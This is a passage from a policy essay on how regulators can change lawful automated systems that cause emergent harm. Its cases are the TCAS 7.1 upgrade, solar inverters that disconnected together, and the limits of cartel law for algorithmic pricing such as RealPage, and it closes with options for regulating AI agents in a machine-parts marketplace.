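Compensating the fish merchant would not stop another cold store from connecting the same three agents. To prevent a repeat, a regulator may have to change agents that complied with every rule. Authorities usually have to prove a breach before they can order a change, so here they need another source of power. Someone must also pay for the change, and someone should check afterwards whether it worked. Aviation and electricity regulators have both made changes of this kind, and both took many years.

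### Collision-avoidance units that failed to reverse

Airliners carry collision-avoidance units called TCAS. At Überlingen, one crew obeyed the controller instead of its unit, so both aircraft descended, remaining level with each other. If the units had reversed their advice, the other crew might have climbed to safety.

Version 7.0 of TCAS could reverse its advice, but not while both aircraft were climbing or descending at the same height, according to *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008). The units at Überlingen therefore behaved as designed. European states also required airlines by law to carry version 7.0, because it was the only version that fully met the international standard.

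Researchers had predicted the fault two years earlier in simulations for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. Between 2001 and 2005, monitoring linked it to Überlingen, to the near miss over Japan and to eight other events in Europe in which only chance prevented a collision. Analysts found these events only when they went looking for them. The repair then went through these stages:

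| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2000 | Simulations predict the fault |
| July 2002 | Überlingen collision |
| 2004 | European researchers propose new reversal logic |
| June 2008 | A US standards committee approves version 7.1 |
| March 2010 | The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes making it compulsory |
| December 2011 | The European Commission adopts the rule |
| March 2012 | New aircraft must comply |
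| December 2015 | Existing aircraft must comply |

EASA could change the rules without finding that anyone had broken them. The EU's basic aviation law calls for rules that allow "immediate reaction to established causes of accidents and serious incidents", as EASA's *Opinion No 05/2010* (2010) explains. The agency made version 7.1 a condition of using European airspace because its rules for airline operations would have bound only EU airlines.

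Airlines had to pay for the upgrade. The International Air Transport Association estimates in EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2010-03* (2010) that converting half the world's fleet would cost at least €870 million, not counting time out of service. Most of that cost was for older aircraft that needed new hardware, at €150,000 each. US airlines called the rule an "unreasonable economic penalty" in the Air Transport Association's *ATA Comments on EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2010-03* (2010), partly because they expected to replace the same equipment again within a few years.

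The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Chabert and Drévillon estimated that version 7.0's two main weaknesses, the reversal fault and an ambiguous spoken instruction, would cause a collision in Europe every three years. Version 7.1 would lengthen the interval to 12 years. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thought the European estimate was 8 to 16 times too high, which implied a collision every 24 to 48 years. It pointed out that nearly eight years had passed since Überlingen without another collision. The chance of such a gap is about 7% at one collision every three years, and about 72% at one every 24 years. The record therefore fits the FAA's estimate better, although eight years is a short time and crews may have followed the units' advice more faithfully after Überlingen.

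The disagreement affects whether the rule was worth its cost. Suppose the upgrade lasts ten years and a collision kills 300 people. On the European figures, €870 million would prevent 2.5 collisions, or about €1.2 million per life saved. If the true danger was an eighth as large, each life saved would cost over €9 million, which is much harder to justify.

The FAA wanted further study to resolve the discrepancy and invited EASA to take part. The International Air Transport Association asked for immediate improvements to crew training and later deadlines for the upgrade. EASA replied that earlier training campaigns had achieved little and that the risk required a rapid upgrade. The agency went ahead, but gave existing aircraft until December 2015 instead of March 2014.

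### Solar plants that switched off together

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire caused faults on power lines in Southern California, and solar plants stopped supplying about 1,200 megawatts (Troutman Energy Report, 2017). The plants stopped because of their inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. According to ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW of Solar*, some inverters stopped because of false readings of the grid's frequency. Others stopped because the voltage had moved more than 10% from its normal level. One plant pausing to protect itself does little harm, but when many pause at once, the grid can lose as much power as a large power station supplies.

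The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, formed a task force with its western regional body. NERC's standard specified the conditions in which a plant had to stay connected. Outside those conditions a plant could disconnect, but many owners had read the standard as requiring it. The task force reported in June 2017, ten months after the fire, and NERC then sent the industry an alert that recommended new settings. Owners had to reply to the alert but were not required to adopt the settings.

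Similar events kept happening, including these:

| Date | Place | Solar power lost (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Southern California | 1,200 |
| October 2017 | Southern California | 900 |
| April 2018 | Southern California | 880 |
| May 2018 | Southern California | 710 |
| July 2020 | Southern California | 1,000 |
| May 2021 | Texas | 1,100 |
| June 2022 | Texas | 1,700 |
| April 2023 | Utah | 920 |

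Manufacturers quickly fixed the false frequency readings, which played no part in the October 2017 event. But other protective settings could also make inverters cut output, and developers kept building new plants. In the 2021 event, plants up to 200 miles from the fault reduced their output (NERC, 2021). After the Utah event, NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* still urged the industry to act voluntarily.

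Binding standards had been possible since the 2005 Act that followed the Ohio blackout. Under the Act, NERC drafts standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order NERC to draft one and can make standards enforceable. In 2017 the law firm Morgan Lewis suggested that the Blue Cut report might lead FERC to act, but FERC did not order a full set of standards for inverters until October 2023. In 2025 it approved three, which together require plants to record disturbances, investigate unexpected losses of output and stay connected through most faults. The standard on staying connected applies from October 2026, ten years after the fire. Owners pay for the changes, but can claim an exemption for existing plants whose hardware can't meet parts of that standard.

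The voluntary approach was a reasonable start because it fixed a known defect faster than a regulation could have, but NERC and FERC relied on it for too long. By 2018 they had seen the same kind of failure four times and had good reason to start work on a binding rule.

### Why cartel law struggles with pricing programs

Cartel law gives regulators strong powers, but only if they can prove some form of coordination. In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. In both places, a firm may watch its rivals' prices and adjust its own. The American lawyer Donald Turner pointed out in 1962 that a court could hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals when setting prices.

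Pricing programs can raise prices within those limits. The German petrol stations' margins rose after local rivals all adopted pricing software, and nobody has shown that the stations agreed to anything. A prosecutor who searched for messages between them might find none.

A case is easier to bring when rivals give private data to the same software company. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a judge approved a settlement in May 2026. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025).

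The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would bar RealPage, with narrow exceptions, from using other landlords' nonpublic data to recommend a rent. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old and did not come from current leases. If a landlord limited how far the recommended rent could move in a day, the limit would have to be the same for rises and falls. A court-appointed monitor would check RealPage's compliance.

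One term applies even when no private data is shared. RealPage sometimes uses an artificial demand curve, which estimates how renters respond to price without drawing on real leases. The term bars it from using the same curve for competing owners' buildings in the same urban area. This addresses the risk that identical components will act alike.

But RealPage may still use public data, such as the rents that landlords advertise. Under a later judgment in the same litigation, published by the US Department of Justice, data does not become nonpublic just because a company charges for access to it. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations needed only each other's past prices. A dozen landlords' programs could track advertised rents and push them up together without breaching this settlement.

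### Five responses compared

Other measures differ mainly in whether they cover programs that only react to one another:

| Measure | What the authority must show | Covers pooling of rivals' data? | Covers separate programs that react? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK market investigation | Something about the market harms competition | Yes | Yes | Available since 2003 |
| Section 32f of Germany's competition act | A significant and lasting disruption of competition | Yes | Yes | Available since November 2023 |
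| California's AB 325 | An agreement involving shared pricing software, or pressure to adopt its prices | Yes | No | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's rent law | Landlords used software that combines their data to recommend rents | Yes | No | Took effect in December 2025, after RealPage sued to block it |
| RealPage settlement | A breach of its terms | Yes, by RealPage | No | Approved in May 2026 |

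AB 325 covers software that uses competitors' data, even if the data is public. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a claimant doesn't have to show at the outset that the firms are unlikely to have acted independently. New York's law covers only housing. RealPage argued that this law would violate its right to free speech by banning advice based even on public rents. Both laws are written for software that several firms share, so neither would apply if forty firms each wrote their own program and the programs gradually learned to avoid price cuts.

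Competition authorities in the UK and Germany can order changes to a market without finding that anyone broke the law. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can do this through a market investigation. In 2009 its predecessor ordered the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two largest Scottish airports, because common ownership was restricting competition. BAA went to court and did not sell Stansted until 2013. Either authority could use its power to limit how often pricing programs change prices, though neither has done so yet.

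Before Germany's Federal Cartel Office can order remedies under section 32f, it must complete an inquiry into the sector and show that its other powers are unlikely to be enough. The remedies include access to data and, as a last resort, the sale of part of a company. The office opened its first case under the section in 2025, on wholesale fuel prices. The petrol-station study might justify an inquiry into retail pricing software, but the office would still have to show that the programs, and not something else, were disrupting competition.

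### Objections to changing lawful systems

The aviation rule and the UK and German powers change only what firms must do in future. Firms can reasonably complain that they cannot plan if lawful conduct may later become unacceptable, but this objection would be decisive only if regulators punished past conduct. An order can even make planning easier. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that RealPage's lawyer welcomed the department's willingness to "bless the legality" of its product changes. The settlement does not give RealPage complete certainty, because North Carolina is still pursuing its own case, as WSOC-TV confirmed with the state's attorney general.

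Proportionality is harder to judge for emergent harm than for a faulty part. The FAA and EASA disagreed about the danger by a factor of at least eight, even though both had years of flight data. A competition authority will usually know less, so it could begin with a cheap, reversible remedy. Since 2024, UK law has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority to trial some remedies before making them permanent.

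It may also seem unfair to make blameless firms pay for changes. The usual answer is that they profit from the activity and can often make the change most cheaply, but this is less convincing when they followed an official instruction. Germany once required small solar plants to disconnect if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, slightly above the normal 50. This was harmless when there were few plants, but as their numbers grew, the rule threatened to disconnect far more power at once than the European grid could safely lose. In 2012 the government ordered changes to about 315,000 plants. Electricity customers paid most of the cost through grid charges and a renewable-energy levy, which seems fair because the rule had created the danger.

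A rule can cause the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because sellers could now see when a rival undercut them. A regulator that publishes live prices for a machine-parts marketplace could make the same mistake.

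TCAS has had similar trouble with wording. Some crews misheard an early instruction, "reduce climb", as an instruction to climb. Version 7.0 therefore used "adjust vertical speed", but several European airlines found that when this was the first instruction, crews still moved the wrong way in close to 5% of cases. Version 7.1 uses "level off". Boeing objected that the new instruction could cause unnecessarily sharp manoeuvres and set off further warnings. EASA replied that its data suggested there would be fewer unwanted warnings.

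None of this justifies leaving a known danger alone, but it does mean that a regulator should test a new rule with many components together, introduce it gradually and set a date to review the results. The reviewer should not be the team that wrote the rule, and should have access to the incident data that justified it.

### What to regulate

A regulator can write rules for the components, for the medium they share or for the outcome.

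Rules for components work best when engineers know which response is dangerous and many components share it. TCAS suited this approach well because every manufacturer built to the same specification. But such rules become outdated. The EU regulation named version 7.1, so EASA later had to propose amending it to allow a newer system that had proved equivalent. For AI agents, whose models and prompts may change every month, a rule that specified the software would be outdated almost immediately.

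Rules for the shared medium are better when components vary or change quickly, because the regulator does not need to know how each one works. The price bands that US exchanges adopted after 2010 are one example. Another is Austria's 2011 rule that petrol stations could raise prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them at any time. A station that raises its price at noon cannot tell whether its rivals will do the same, and if they do not, it can only cut its price again. Control of the medium also helps a regulator enforce rules for components. EASA, for example, warned foreign airlines that they could lose permission to fly in the EU if they did not install version 7.1.

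Under an outcome rule, the regulator sets the required result and lets firms decide how to achieve it. The new inverter standard works roughly this way, since a plant must stay connected through a fault but its owner can choose the equipment and settings. This is practical because inspectors can measure each plant's response separately. A rule that average prices must not rise by more than 10% would be much harder to apply to forty firms, because each could blame the other thirty-nine. The regulator would have to make the marketplace operator responsible for the average and allow for increases in the cost of steel.

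For the machine-parts marketplace, I would not start with the agents themselves.

The operator could collect offers and match them once an hour. This would slow the agents' reactions to one another and be easy to undo. If joint tests then showed that one widely used model was causing the price rises, a rule for that model would be more precise. Exceeding a limit on average prices could trigger a review instead of a penalty. An open environment has no operator to match the offers, so a regulator would have to rely mainly on rules for components. It could enforce them only against the makers, hosts and deployers it could find.
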